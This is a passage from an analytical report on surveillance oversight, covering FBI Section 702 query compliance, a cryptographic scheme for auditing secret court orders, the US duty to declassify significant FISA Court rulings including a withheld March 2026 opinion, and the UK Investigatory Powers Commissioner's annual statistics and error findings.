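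Before 2024, DOJ checked only samples from selected offices, so older rates are hard to compare with newer ones. The board's staff cite a failure rate of 5.29 per cent for December 2023 to May 2024. The rate was that high largely because one analyst had misunderstood the rules, and without his searches it would have been 1.61 per cent. An average can also obscure a high failure rate in one office. In reviews of 17 FBI divisions that the FISA Court summarised in March 2025, 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9 per cent) failed the main standard, but in one division 46 of 396 (11.6 per cent) failed. Those reviews included searches about foreigners.

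The filter affects these rates more than its defenders acknowledge. From April 2024 until the FBI switched it off, a filter search for an American would normally have broken the rules, even if the analyst had a good reason, because the filter had no step for getting approval or recording a written justification. If analysts had made 1,000 such searches in the inspector general's year, a number used only for illustration, the compliance rate would have been about 89 per cent instead of 98.6. A rate close to 100 therefore depends heavily on the log being complete.

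### Searches that agents may be avoiding

In April 2024 the FISA Court treated the steep decline in searches as a sign in itself that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. Staff of the oversight board, and witnesses interviewed by the inspector general, worry that agents now search too little. An agent who doesn't check whether a suspected terrorist abroad has been in touch with someone in the United States could miss an attack.

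DOJ suggested several reasons to the board's staff. A search for an American now involves a long form and a lawyer's approval, constant audits tire people out, and agents fear discipline for a simple mistake. The FBI also considers compliance when deciding on bonuses and promotions for the heads of its field offices. Agents can avoid breaking the search rules by not searching at all, so these incentives may discourage proper searches as well as improper ones.

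DOJ also has anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff read through Section 702 material by hand instead of searching it. If this is common, the published count could fall while staff keep reading Americans' messages, but less efficiently. Neither DOJ nor the FBI has systematically studied the decline, and the inspector general's evidence on its causes is mostly what witnesses noticed or heard from colleagues. The concern that the FBI is missing useful searches is reasonable, but there is no estimate of how many it has missed.

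### One web page among 61 orders

A complete count can still fail to show what kind of record the government obtained. The FISA Court issued 61 orders for business records in 2019. In May 2020 the Senate came one vote short of adopting an amendment to bar the government from using that power to collect records of web browsing and internet searches. Senator Wyden, one of its sponsors, then asked the Director of National Intelligence, John Ratcliffe, about such collection.

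Ratcliffe replied on 6 November 2020 that none of the 61 orders had produced such records. The New York Times asked his office and the FBI whether "web browsing" included a list of everyone who had visited a particular site. On 25 November Ratcliffe sent Wyden a correction, saying that one of the orders had produced logs showing which computers in a foreign country had visited a single American web page.

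The published figure of 61 was correct both before and after the letter. But senators could not learn from it whether the amendment would have affected any existing surveillance, which they needed to know. As with the FBI's filter, the mistake came from reading an ordinary term narrowly. Officials had apparently thought of browsing as one person's visits to many sites and overlooked many people's visits to one site. A breakdown by type of record would have helped only if it had defined browsing to include both.

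### Audits and inspectors

The most direct way to check a count is to read the records behind it. When an FBI analyst runs a labelled search for an American, the system stores the search term, the date, the analyst's identity and the written justification. An FBI audit team and DOJ lawyers each review these records every week.

Auditing every search is far more thorough than the old system, in which DOJ usually looked at 90 days of searches in selected offices and reached some small offices only once every four years. Under the 2024 law, however, DOJ's duty to do so was set to expire by 20 April 2026 at the latest.

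The two audits also overlap. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI team was short of staff and was checking the same searches as the DOJ lawyers, and recommended that the two divide the work better. It did not compare their results, partly because each audit could influence the other and partly because the FBI team kept its findings in an internal spreadsheet and had not published a final report. *DC Think Tank Says It Wants FBI FISA Compliance Docs* (Dreid, 2025) reports on a lawsuit that accuses DOJ of withholding records of an FBI audit of its Section 702 compliance.

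The DOJ inspector general can ask questions that a weekly audit doesn't cover. His staff interviewed 26 people and examined whether the new rules, the training and the computer systems worked. He concluded that the widespread violations of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, but one year of data could not show that the problem was over. However, he works inside DOJ and, as with the compliance rates, often has to rely on what its other offices have recorded.

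No routine check of the search logs could have found the filter, because its searches weren't in them. DOJ found it during a field office review, when its staff could ask how analysts worked. Auditors' ability to inspect the tools therefore matters as much as the number of log entries they read.

### A cryptographic check on secret orders

Audits require the public to trust the auditors. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that would let anyone check some facts about secret surveillance without seeing the underlying documents. The system is designed for ordinary criminal investigations, in which a US judge orders a technology company to hand over a customer's data and often seals the order. Judges sometimes forget to unseal these orders when the secrecy period ends. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park)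 made an earlier proposal for the FISA Court.

The system uses a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and to which participants can add entries but from which nobody can delete them. A surveillance case would go through these steps:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, together with the date on which the seal expires. A commitment is a string of characters that fixes the contents of a document without revealing them, rather like a locked box left in a public place.
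2. The investigating agency sends its demand to the company. It posts a commitment to the demand and a zero-knowledge proof that the demand matches the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's entry on the ledger, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to what it supplied and a proof that this was no more than the order allowed.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment and can check that the released order is the original one.

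To make a commitment, the judge puts the order *m* and a secret random number *r* into a public formula, which gives *c* = Commit(*m*, *r*). Only *c* goes on the ledger. To open the commitment, she publishes *m* and *r*, and anyone can run the formula to check that it gives the same *c*. She can't substitute a different order later, because finding another *m* and *r* that produce the same *c* is too hard in practice. The random number prevents a suspect from guessing the wording of an order and running it through the formula to test the guess.

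A zero-knowledge proof convinces the reader that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose the judge's commitment *c*₁ contains an email address, and the agency's commitment *c*₂ should contain the same one. The agency can prove, without disclosing the address, that it knows contents *m*₁ and *m*₂ that open the two commitments and that *m*₁ = *m*₂. If linking the two entries would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that its demand matches one of the orders issued in the past month.

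An agency that demanded data from an account the judge had not approved could not produce a valid proof. But anyone who kept the secret random values used to create the proof system could later forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several trusted institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the office that administers the federal courts, create those values together, so that forgery is impossible as long as at least one of them behaves honestly and destroys its part.

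### Adding up secret numbers

The same system lets judges calculate national totals without telling anyone their own figures. Each judge splits her number into twelve random-looking shares and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts. Recovering the number takes all twelve shares, and any eleven reveal nothing about it. The courts then jointly run a calculation that reveals only the final result.

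In a simpler version with three courts and two judges, all the arithmetic keeps only the last three digits. Judge A has issued 7 orders and splits the number into three shares, one for each court: 412, 903 and 692, which add up to 2,007, or 7. Judge B has issued 5 and splits it into 150, 333 and 522, which add up to 1,005, or 5. The first court adds its two shares and gets 562, the second gets 236 and the third 214. The three results add up to 1,012, or 12, which is the correct total. None of the courts has learned how many orders each judge issued.

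Frankle and colleagues tested such calculations on random numbers, with each participant simulated as a separate process on one 16-core computer. Their simplest method, which relies on two institutions not to collude, added the figures of 400 participants in just under 75 seconds. They estimated that it would take about three minutes for the entire federal judiciary, which has roughly 900 judges.

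They also tested a more flexible method, which can answer questions such as how many judges issued more than ten orders for Google data. When every judge took part in the whole calculation, a simple sum for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes, and the time grew with the square of the number of judges. When twelve appeals courts did most of the calculation, a sum for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, excluding the time needed to send the shares. Questions about thresholds still took much longer to answer, with large tests taking tens of minutes.

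These times are short enough for a report that appears once or twice a year. The tests make it hard to argue that such totals are too computationally demanding, though they don't show how the system would perform on real court networks or with judges who enter the wrong number. The joint calculation could also protect numbers that the participants are unwilling to show even to one another, but the total would still be only as accurate as the numbers entered.

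### Acts that never reach the log

Suppose an agency runs 100 searches but its system logs only 80 of them. Auditors read the 80 entries and find one violation, a compliance rate of 98.75 per cent. The cryptographic system verifies a proof for each of the other 79 entries and gives a correct total of 80. The log and these results would be the same if the agency had run only those 80 searches, so no check that uses only the log can reveal the other 20.

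Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match real events. Their system relies partly on the agency that demands data and the company that receives the demand to check each other. If the agency posts one demand on the ledger and sends the company another, the company can tell the judge. If the company posts a false entry, the agency can report it. If the two work together and post nothing, the system won't detect it, and the judge in a later trial would have to ask whether the ledger contains entries for the evidence.

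That last safeguard would do little for Section 702, because most intelligence never becomes evidence in a trial. Also, when the FBI searches data it already holds, no second party sees the search. The phone or email company that supplied the messages cannot know whose messages an analyst later picks out, so the FBI's own system makes the only record of the search.

Engineers could reduce the risk by logging activity in the database itself instead of separately in each search screen. Since the participants filter ran a new search of the raw data, such a log would probably have recorded it from the start. Someone would still have had to decide which recorded operations counted as U.S. person queries, and until February 2025 the FBI would have left out those made with the filter.

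## The duty to declassify significant court opinions

The public knows about the FBI's participants filter because the FISA Court described it in an opinion and the law required the government to review that opinion for release. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 created this duty, which is codified at 50 U.S.C. § 1872. The section is less than a page long, and most disputes about it concern the meaning of a few phrases.

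### What the law requires

Section 1872 covers rulings of the FISA Court and of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from it. A ruling qualifies if it contains "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". The text on GovInfo gives only one example, an interpretation of the phrase "specific selection term". Such a term is the name, account or address that limits a demand for records to particular people, and interpreting the phrase loosely could allow bulk collection again.

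A routine order that applies settled law to another suspect doesn't qualify. On a strict reading, an opinion that listed hundreds of violations without interpreting the law wouldn't qualify either, although a judge who finds a violation usually has to explain what the rule means.

The section doesn't specify who decides which interpretations are significant, but it assigns the review to the Director of National Intelligence, who must consult the Attorney General, so in practice the executive branch decides. Outsiders can't contest its choices because they don't know which rulings the Director has left out. Congress is better placed, because the Justice Department must give the relevant committees a classified copy of each significant ruling within 45 days, and their members could object if one never reached the public.

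After the review, the Director must publish the ruling "to the greatest extent practicable". The law doesn't define this phrase, but it allows a version with passages blacked out. When ODNI released the March 2025 opinion, it said it had consulted the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center about what had to stay secret. Many of the redactions covered details of particular targets, techniques and technology, while the legal analysis was unclassified.

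A presidential order forbids officials to classify a passage to hide a violation of the law or spare an agency embarrassment, and ODNI said its review had guarded against this. But the agencies whose conduct the court was judging took part in the review, and readers cannot see the redacted text.

The Director can also withhold a ruling altogether if he determines that this is necessary to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods. He must then publish an unclassified statement, prepared by the Attorney General, that summarises the court's interpretation. As far as national security allows, the statement must also describe the context of the case and the laws on which the court relied. It must specify that the Attorney General prepared it and that it is not part of the opinion. This disclaimer matters because the Attorney General's department argues the government's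 side before the FISA Court, and would be summarising a judgment against its own side when the government has lost.

### The 180-day limit

Until 2024 the law set no deadline for the declassification review. An April 2022 opinion on FBI searches became public about a year later. In a lawsuit over another ruling, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the FISA Court had been examining new questions about Section 702 since at least late 2020. The court had issued at least one opinion on them, but the government had not released it, and Congress had to decide by the end of 2023 whether to renew Section 702.

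In April 2024 Congress required the Director to finish each review as soon as practicable, and no later than 180 days after starting it. Read literally, the section sets no date by which a review must start and no separate deadline for publication afterwards. According to *Senators* (2026), a news item on the website VPNLab.io, the government makes a stricter promise in its public documentation, which is a review within 180 days of the ruling.

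ODNI met that stricter standard for four rulings in 2025, but not for the ruling of March 2026:

| Ruling | What the FISA Court decided | Release date | Days from ruling to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | Refused an FBI request to use a classified technique | 11 July 2025 | 164 |
| 20 February 2025 | Refused the Section 702 certification on the drug trade | 19 August 2025 | 180 |
| 18 March 2025 | Renewed the existing Section 702 certifications | 12 September 2025 | 178 |
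| 9 April 2025 | Approved the amended drug-trade certification | 19 August 2025 | 132 |
| 17 March 2026 | Approved another year of collection, but reportedly objected to filtering tools | Still secret on 4 December 2026 | 262 by that date |

ODNI released two of the 2025 rulings in the last two days of the period, which suggests that the timing depended more on the deadline than on the amount of work. It released the April ruling sooner, together with the February ruling, probably because both concerned the same certification. Readers therefore learned of the refusal and the government's successful second attempt on the same day.

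The limit has cut the wait roughly in half, judging by the April 2022 opinion. Six months is still a long time for Section 702, because the court approves certifications for only a year. By the time the public could read the March 2025 opinion, about half of the collection it authorised had already taken place.

### What the 2025 opinions added to the counts

ODNI's totals for 2025 include the January refusal among 278 orders and the February refusal among three. Because these totals combine approvals with refusals, readers can't tell from them that the judges refused anything, or why.

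As ODNI explains, Congress expanded FISA's definition of foreign intelligence in 2024 to include information about the international production, distribution and financing of opioids, cocaine and other drugs that cause overdose deaths. The February case began when the government asked to use Section 702 to collect this information.

Under FISA's definition, information about a foreigner need only relate to the threat, but information about an American must be necessary for countering it. The difference matters in drug cases because traffickers abroad have customers, couriers and relatives in the United States. If a trafficker's cousin in Texas emails him about his new house, the email may loosely relate to the drug trade, since drug money paid for the house, but be of no use in stopping the trade.

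The NSA's and CIA's rules lacked this standard, and the court approved the certification only after the government amended them. The opinions show that the new definition was not sufficient on its own and that the judges obtained a change in the agencies' rules. Someone who knew only that the court issued three Section 702 orders could just as easily have concluded that it approved three requests without difficulty.

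The arguments about drugs also affected the older programmes. While the drug certification was pending, the court appointed outside lawyers to advise on renewing the existing certifications. According to ODNI, they assessed how the government's reading of the law in the drug case would affect how it applied its rules in the others. An interpretation that the court accepts in one case can change what the agencies do under all its orders, and a count of those orders does not show this.

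The January ruling is less informative because readers who don't know what the classified technique is can't tell how much the court has ruled out. Still, its release reveals that the judges barred a method, which the figure of 278 orders gives no reason to suspect. The release also shows that the government can publish a ruling about a secret method by blacking out the method, which weakens any claim that such rulings must stay entirely secret.

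### From a released opinion to the 2024 law

The April 2022 opinion shows how a released ruling can influence legislation. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a blog post by Locke Step that favours a warrant requirement, reports that the court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. The FBI had searched for people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's death, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

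The opinion identified groups of Americans whom the FBI had searched for without a proper reason, and members of both parties could find people they cared about among them. Congress could not have identified these groups from the statistics, which one user's batch jobs had inflated to millions of searches in 2021. ODNI later released two more opinions. The ACLU's *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse* describes them as heavily redacted, but they still revealed that the FBI had searched Section 702 data for a sitting state judge.

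Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023, so these opinions came out while Congress was debating its renewal. After a short extension, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act in April 2024. The Act contains the current approval rules for FBI searches about Americans, the ban on most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and the 180-day limit.

The opinion can't have caused all of this. ODNI notes that the Act put into law several measures the FBI had already adopted, and the FBI had begun changing its systems in 2021, before the court wrote the opinion. Congressional committees would also have received the classified text long before the public did.

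Publication probably had more influence on whether the measures became binding. Without the Act, a later FBI director could have dropped them by changing internal policy. The published opinions also gave critics material to argue for a stricter measure, a warrant requirement, which failed in the House on a 212-212 tie.

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

Section 1872 sets no penalty for missing the 180-day limit, doesn't expressly let anyone sue, and doesn't make a ruling public automatically when the time runs out. Members of Congress can complain or hold up legislation the government wants, and outsiders can ask a judge to order disclosure under other laws. Both groups have sought the release of the 17 March 2026 ruling in these ways. In that ruling, the court reportedly objected to the agencies' filtering tools.

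The government had until 13 September, counting from the date of the ruling. Section 702 was due to expire in April, so even a release that met the deadline could have come months after the vote for which members most needed the opinion. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, tried to bring the release forward. In a floor speech on 30 April, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), he argued that two more weeks were "more than enough time to carefully redact a single document".

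His bill would have required release, but he needed unanimous consent to pass it. The American Prospect reports that Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chair, objected.

Congress extended Section 702 by 45 days. The Intercept (2026) reports that Wyden had wanted a shorter extension but won a concession. Cotton and the committee's top Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask the executive branch to release the opinion within 15 days. In their letter, which Wyden's office published in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, they wrote that they "expect" the review to be finished and the opinion released in that time, so that the opinion could inform the Senate's debate on renewal.

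Both men support the programme, so supporters as well as critics wanted the opinion published. But the letter had no legal force, and 15 May passed without a release, as Wyden's office complained in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*.

On 3 June Wyden (2026) told his colleagues that he had described the court's findings in a classified letter, which they and their cleared staff could read in a secure Senate office. Senators could therefore vote with some knowledge of the ruling, but they could not quote it in debate, explain to voters how it had influenced them, or ask an outside lawyer whether the court or the government had the better argument. Wyden could say in public only that the ruling described "serious abuses". He has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, and the public cannot check whether his description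 is fair.

The statutory deadline also passed without a release, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported. On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, another Democratic senator, wrote to Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, and Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, accusing the administration of breaking the law. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reported that they demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November, and that Blanche had earlier promised lawmakers that the government would meet the declassification deadline.

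The government has said little in its defence. ODNI and the Justice Department did not immediately answer Starks, and Warner's office told him that neither of Clayton's two predecessors had responded to the committee leaders' request. Accounts of the dispute from late November and early December still describe the ruling as secret and mention no reply to the senators.

Under the law, the 180 days run from the start of the review, so officials could argue for a later deadline. That would have given them only a few more weeks, because Cotton and Warner wrote around the end of April that the review was already under way. On this reading, the period ended in late October at the latest.

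The Justice Department has reportedly appealed the ruling and may prefer to wait for the result, but section 1872 makes no exception for rulings under appeal.

Officials could also argue that describing the tools would reveal how analysts work. This is more plausible for NSA's tools than for the FBI's, since ODNI published the court's account of the participants filter in 2025. Wyden's two-week timeline may also have been optimistic, because ODNI consulted five agencies or departments about the previous year's opinion. But if even a redacted opinion would be too dangerous to release, the Director can waive the duty, and the public would then get the Attorney General's summary. No waiver or summary has been reported.

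### Collection after the law expired

Section 702 lapsed while the opinion was still secret. According to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, the House had passed a bill to renew it until April 2029 by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have required ODNI to review every FBI search for an American each month and created criminal penalties for officials who knowingly broke the search rules. It did not require warrants, and it contained an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up.

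The House also rejected a three-week extension, 198 to 218. According to Locke Step, Democrats would not back an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing finance regulator, remained the President's choice for acting head of ODNI, and 19 Republicans voted against this one because it lacked a warrant requirement. The secret opinion was one of several reasons for the lapse, and probably not the main one.

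All of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702, was repealed at the end of 12 June. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Congress had written the repeal date into the law in advance. Michigan Public (2026) reported that collection would still continue because a court authorises it annually. The Brennan Center adds that Congress had planned for a lapse. Certifications already in force, and the instructions to companies under them, remain valid until they expire.

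The court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026. The statute has expired, so collection now depends on that ruling, which Americans cannot read.

The duty to publish that ruling did not lapse, because section 1872 belongs to Title VI of FISA. But the duty to publish the agencies' rules for handling Americans' information may have lapsed. When ODNI released those rules with the March 2025 opinion, it cited a provision of Section 702 as the reason. If that provision has lapsed, the government may be free to keep future versions of the rules secret.

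According to Banner and Backbone, Clayton testified to Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal because he feared that internet companies might refuse to comply.

Cotton and Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, had asked the executive branch to prepare for a gap by identifying the targets it might lose, looking for other lawful methods and, if necessary, drafting a new executive order. The FISA Court does not approve collection that rests only on an executive order, so shifting collection to such an order would produce no rulings for section 1872 to cover.

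In November Clayton, Blanche and the CIA Director asked Congress to restore the law, and according to Locke Step they wanted action by 9 December. Supporters hoped to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Twenty-seven advocacy groups objected because members who wanted a warrant requirement might then have no way to support one except by voting against the entire defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November and that the ruling remained unpublished.

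Other documents that might inform the vote are also unavailable to the public. According to Banner and Backbone, the Director and the Attorney General have sent Congress four successive half-yearly reports on compliance with Section 702 without declassifying any of them.

### Asking judges to order release

On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued ODNI under the Freedom of Information Act for the March 2026 opinion. It had requested the opinion in October and received no response. A judge can order an agency to release wrongly withheld records, but the Act exempts properly classified information. EPIC would therefore probably have to persuade the judge that section 1872 limits this exemption, or that the government could release at least part of the opinion without harm.

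The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has already lost a similar case. It sued for significant FISA Court opinions, including ones from before June 2015, when section 1872 became law. The government withheld six of the opinions in full. EFF argued that the 2015 Act required their release, but the government said the duty did not cover rulings older than the Act.

The text can support arguments both for and against applying the duty to past rulings. It refers to "each decision, order, or opinion issued" by the court and gives no starting date, so it can describe past rulings as easily as future ones. But judges usually assume that a new law applies only from its passage unless Congress says otherwise, and the section doesn't mention the nearly four decades of earlier rulings that the Director would have had to review.

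In March 2019 a federal court ruled for the government. In EFF's account of the case, *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*, Mackey (2019) wrote that the decision had weakened a key provision of the reform. The decision still matters because an old interpretation can guide surveillance for as long as agencies and judges rely on it. For example, the surveillance court's reading of "relevant" supported the bulk collection of call records for years before the public learned of it.

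The ACLU instead based its case on the First Amendment, asking the FISA Court to recognise a public right to read the court's significant rulings, with only the redactions necessary to protect a compelling government interest. According to the ACLU, the rulings it wanted appear to cover bulk searches of Yahoo customers' email, government malware, and attempts to make technology companies weaken their encryption or hand over source code.

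A successful claim to a constitutional right of access would have given the public much more than section 1872 does. The right would have covered rulings from before 2015, judges would have had the final say on redactions, and Congress could not have repealed it.

In 2020 the FISA Court rejected the claim that the public has a First Amendment right to see its opinions, because it is a specialised court that deals with national security. The ACLU then asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and the government argued that the justices had no power to do so.

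The Supreme Court refused to hear the case, as the ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge* reports. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissented. Gorsuch described the questions about public access and the Court's own authority as matters of grave national importance that deserved the Court's time, in a passage quoted in Americans for Prosperity's *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on “secret law”*.

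Refusing to hear a case leaves the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it. The public can therefore read the older rulings only if the government or the FISA Court's judges choose to release them. EPIC has one advantage over EFF, because a ruling from 2026 is plainly recent enough for section 1872 to apply.

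## The UK commissioner's annual reports

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, writes Britain's annual report on surveillance. He is a retired senior judge who is independent of the intelligence agencies, and his office (IPCO) oversees about 600 public authorities, from the security service MI5 to local councils. In the United States, the head of the intelligence agencies publishes the surveillance statistics and decides which court rulings the public can read.

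The commissioner's report on 2025 came out on 29 October 2026. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes its finding that GCHQ could not account for USB sticks, hard drives and other devices, which GCHQ estimated to number "in the thousands". Some of them may hold data obtained with covert powers. According to *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026), IPCO found that four errors in 2025 met the legal definition of serious, compared with none in 2024. The Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, cited more than 350,000 authorisations to obtain targeted data in 2025, but IPCO lists separate counts, so his figure may not be comparable with IPCO's total for 2024.

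### What section 234 requires

Section 234 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the Commissioner to report to the Prime Minister on each calendar year. The report must include statistics on the use of covert powers and on errors, and describe how well the safeguards for lawyers' and journalists' confidential material worked. It must also cover the purposes for which the intelligence agencies collect data in bulk, the work of the Commissioner's technical advisers, and his office's funding and public engagements.

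The Prime Minister must publish the report and lay it before Parliament. After consulting the Commissioner, he may leave out any part whose publication he thinks would harm national security, the fight against serious crime, the economy or the work of the authorities concerned. He may also leave out a passage if publishing it would be against the public interest, which could cover almost anything. He must tell Parliament whether he has left anything out.

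In earlier years Leveson left details too sensitive to publish out of the draft report and sent them to the Prime Minister in a separate letter. The public learned only that he had written. In his covering letter to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), he explained that he had not needed a separate letter this time because, after "fact and sensitivity checks", he could cover everything in the report itself. But IPCO can cover a matter without disclosing much about it. For some secret powers, it states that it found no problems but won't confirm that anyone has used them.

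Leveson, the Commissioner, submitted the 2024 report on 24 July 2025, 205 days after the end of 2024. Starmer (2025), in *Tuesday 16th December 2025*, told Parliament that he had laid it before both Houses that day, 145 days after Leveson submitted it. About two-fifths of the 350-day wait came after the Commissioner had finished.

### The figures for 2024

IPCO counted 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024, up from 337,615 in 2023. About 95 per cent were for communications data, which record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Police and other law enforcement agencies accounted for 94 per cent of the total, and the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence for less than 5 per cent. The total therefore mostly measures ordinary detective work, and spying could change a lot without visibly affecting it.

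These are the figures for the main powers:

| Power | Authorisations in 2024 | Refusals by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Communications data | 345,567 | officials decide |
| Directed surveillance, such as secretly following someone | 7,157 | officials decide |
| Targeted interception of calls and messages | 3,058 | 1 |
| Targeted equipment interference, such as hacking a phone | 3,028 | 8 |
| Informants and undercover officers | 2,453 | officials decide at first |
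| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
| Bulk warrants of all kinds | 238 | 1 |

The judges also refused three requests to keep material protected by lawyer-client privilege. That makes 13 refusals in about 7,200 applications on which they could rule, or 0.2 per cent. They asked for more information in 93 cases, and most of those applicants then gave a sufficient answer or revised the application. The judges approved more than 98 per cent of applications without asking for more information. This could mean that agencies apply only when they have a good case, or that the judges are too easily satisfied, but the figures don't show which.

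IPCO officials decide most applications for communications data. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected only 65 applications. But they sent back 29,129, or one in eleven, for more work, most often because the applicant had not shown why the data were necessary. The number of rejections alone therefore greatly understates how often officials objected.

Urgent cases were most common in hacking, where they made up 565 of the 3,028 warrants, or 19 per cent. For interception, 264 warrants were urgent, or 9 per cent. Outside the intelligence agencies, 499 of 5,814 directed surveillance authorisations were urgent.

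Readers can sometimes calculate a figure that IPCO hasn't published. IPCO reports 7,157 directed surveillance authorisations in total, including 5,814 for police, councils, prisons and other public bodies. The remaining 1,343 were presumably for the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence.

The figures are least informative about bulk collection. IPCO reports 27 bulk interception warrants, each of which can cover the communications of a great many people abroad, but doesn't estimate how many people they affected. Its reports therefore contain nothing comparable to ODNI's count of 349,823 targets under Section 702.

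IPCO also carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies, 84 of local authorities and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. IPCO counts each team's visit separately, and different teams may visit the same police force in one year, so the inspectors reached fewer than 393 of the 600 authorities.

### Errors, and whether any were serious

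The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up 50% from 222 in 2023. Much of the increase came from MI5, whose errors in handling bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113. These datasets hold information about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to MI5. IPCO attributes the rise to stricter audits of the reasons staff gave for examining the data. Most of the errors were typing mistakes.

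The National Crime Agency's errors with intercepted material also rose, from 18 to 47, but this rise worried the inspectors more. Some of the increase came from the agency's own searches for old mistakes. The inspectors also found poor training and staff who had not followed guidance, and errors were still being reported at the same rate at the end of the year. An increase in reported errors can mean better checking, worse practice or both, and readers need the inspectors' explanation to tell which.

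Police, other public bodies, and phone and internet companies made another 1,730 errors that led to the disclosure of communications data, equal to 0.5 per cent of the number of authorisations.

IPCO states in its summary that none of the year's errors was serious. The annex headed "Serious errors" at the end of the report describes nine cases that IPCO investigated as potentially serious and decided were not. By law, an error is serious only if it caused someone significant harm or prejudice and it is in the public interest to tell that person, in which case the Commissioner must tell them.

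The chapter on errors is less accurate about the annex. It describes the nine cases as attempts to help people in crisis in which officers went to the wrong address, but only three fit that description. In one of those, a police force miswrote a digit of a suicidal caller's phone number and sent officers to a stranger's home. In three other cases, officials sought data without lawful authority, and in two of them they obtained it.

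The case that was hardest to dismiss came from an investigation into child grooming. Police traced an internet address to a home and questioned the people living there, who had nothing to do with the case. The internet company had supplied an incomplete address, with a warning about the problem. The claim that nothing serious happened in 2024 depends on IPCO's judgment that the visit did not cause significant harm. People whom police wrongly question about child abuse might disagree with that judgment.

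The definition also excludes mistakes by phone and internet companies. In early 2024, a fault in one company's systems caused anomalies in the records it supplied to every police force in the country. IPCO was satisfied that nobody was harmed, but the fault could not have counted as a serious error even if someone had been.

### What the inspectors' accounts add

Two of the errors that IPCO investigated came from the housing ministry, which was looking into building owners who had failed to replace unsafe cladding. The ministry's contractors used intermediaries with a false cover story to question 17 people in the property business. The intermediaries did not know they were working for the government. The ministry had no procedures for using covert sources, and because of a gap in the regulations, none of its officials could lawfully have authorised them. It has since stopped this work. Someone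 who read only the error statistics would have seen two more errors involving covert sources and would not have known that a housing ministry was using them.

A dispute with the Foreign Office shows how much inspectors depend on access to documents. The Foreign Secretary can authorise the intelligence agencies to carry out acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. There were 92 of these authorisations in 2024, and no judge has to approve them. During an inspection in November 2023, IPCO found that some of the applications referred to documents its inspectors had not seen, and it asked for them.

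The Foreign Office refused, and on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary, David Cameron, upheld the refusal, saying the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. His department offered instead to keep sharing a summary of the Foreign Secretary's conclusions. (IPCO's summary dates the refusal to 2023, the year of the inspection.)

No public authority had ever refused IPCO a document before. Leveson reviewed the refusal himself, concluded that Cameron was wrong, and asked the new Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, to reconsider. He also made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure. The documents arrived in September 2024, and the Foreign Office has since supplied similar ones promptly. The public still doesn't know what the documents contained. It also doesn't know whether Leveson could have forced a minister who kept refusing to hand them over,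 because the government changed before that was tested.

IPCO has had less success with the old computer system that law enforcement agencies use to manage interception warrants and intercepted material. The Home Office, which runs the system, planned to replace it in 2020. After delays, it restarted the project in 2021 with a less capable design and a target of 2025/26. In July 2024 it abandoned the central replacement and told the agencies to build their own systems.

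IPCO had raised concerns for years. In its 2024 report, it accepted that the old system was stable for the time being but called the lack of a full plan for replacing it "unacceptable". There was still no new system, probably because the Home Office controls the money and the inspectors can only urge it to act.

### Missing devices, urgent requests and a deleted rule

Two successive annual reports have covered the missing storage devices. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check how they issued and tracked removable media. Both were missing what IPCO called "a considerable number" of devices. Some may have held top-secret material, although most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN. The inspectors blamed poor records of who had received and returned the devices. By the 2024 report, new procedures required staff to register each device and return it after use.

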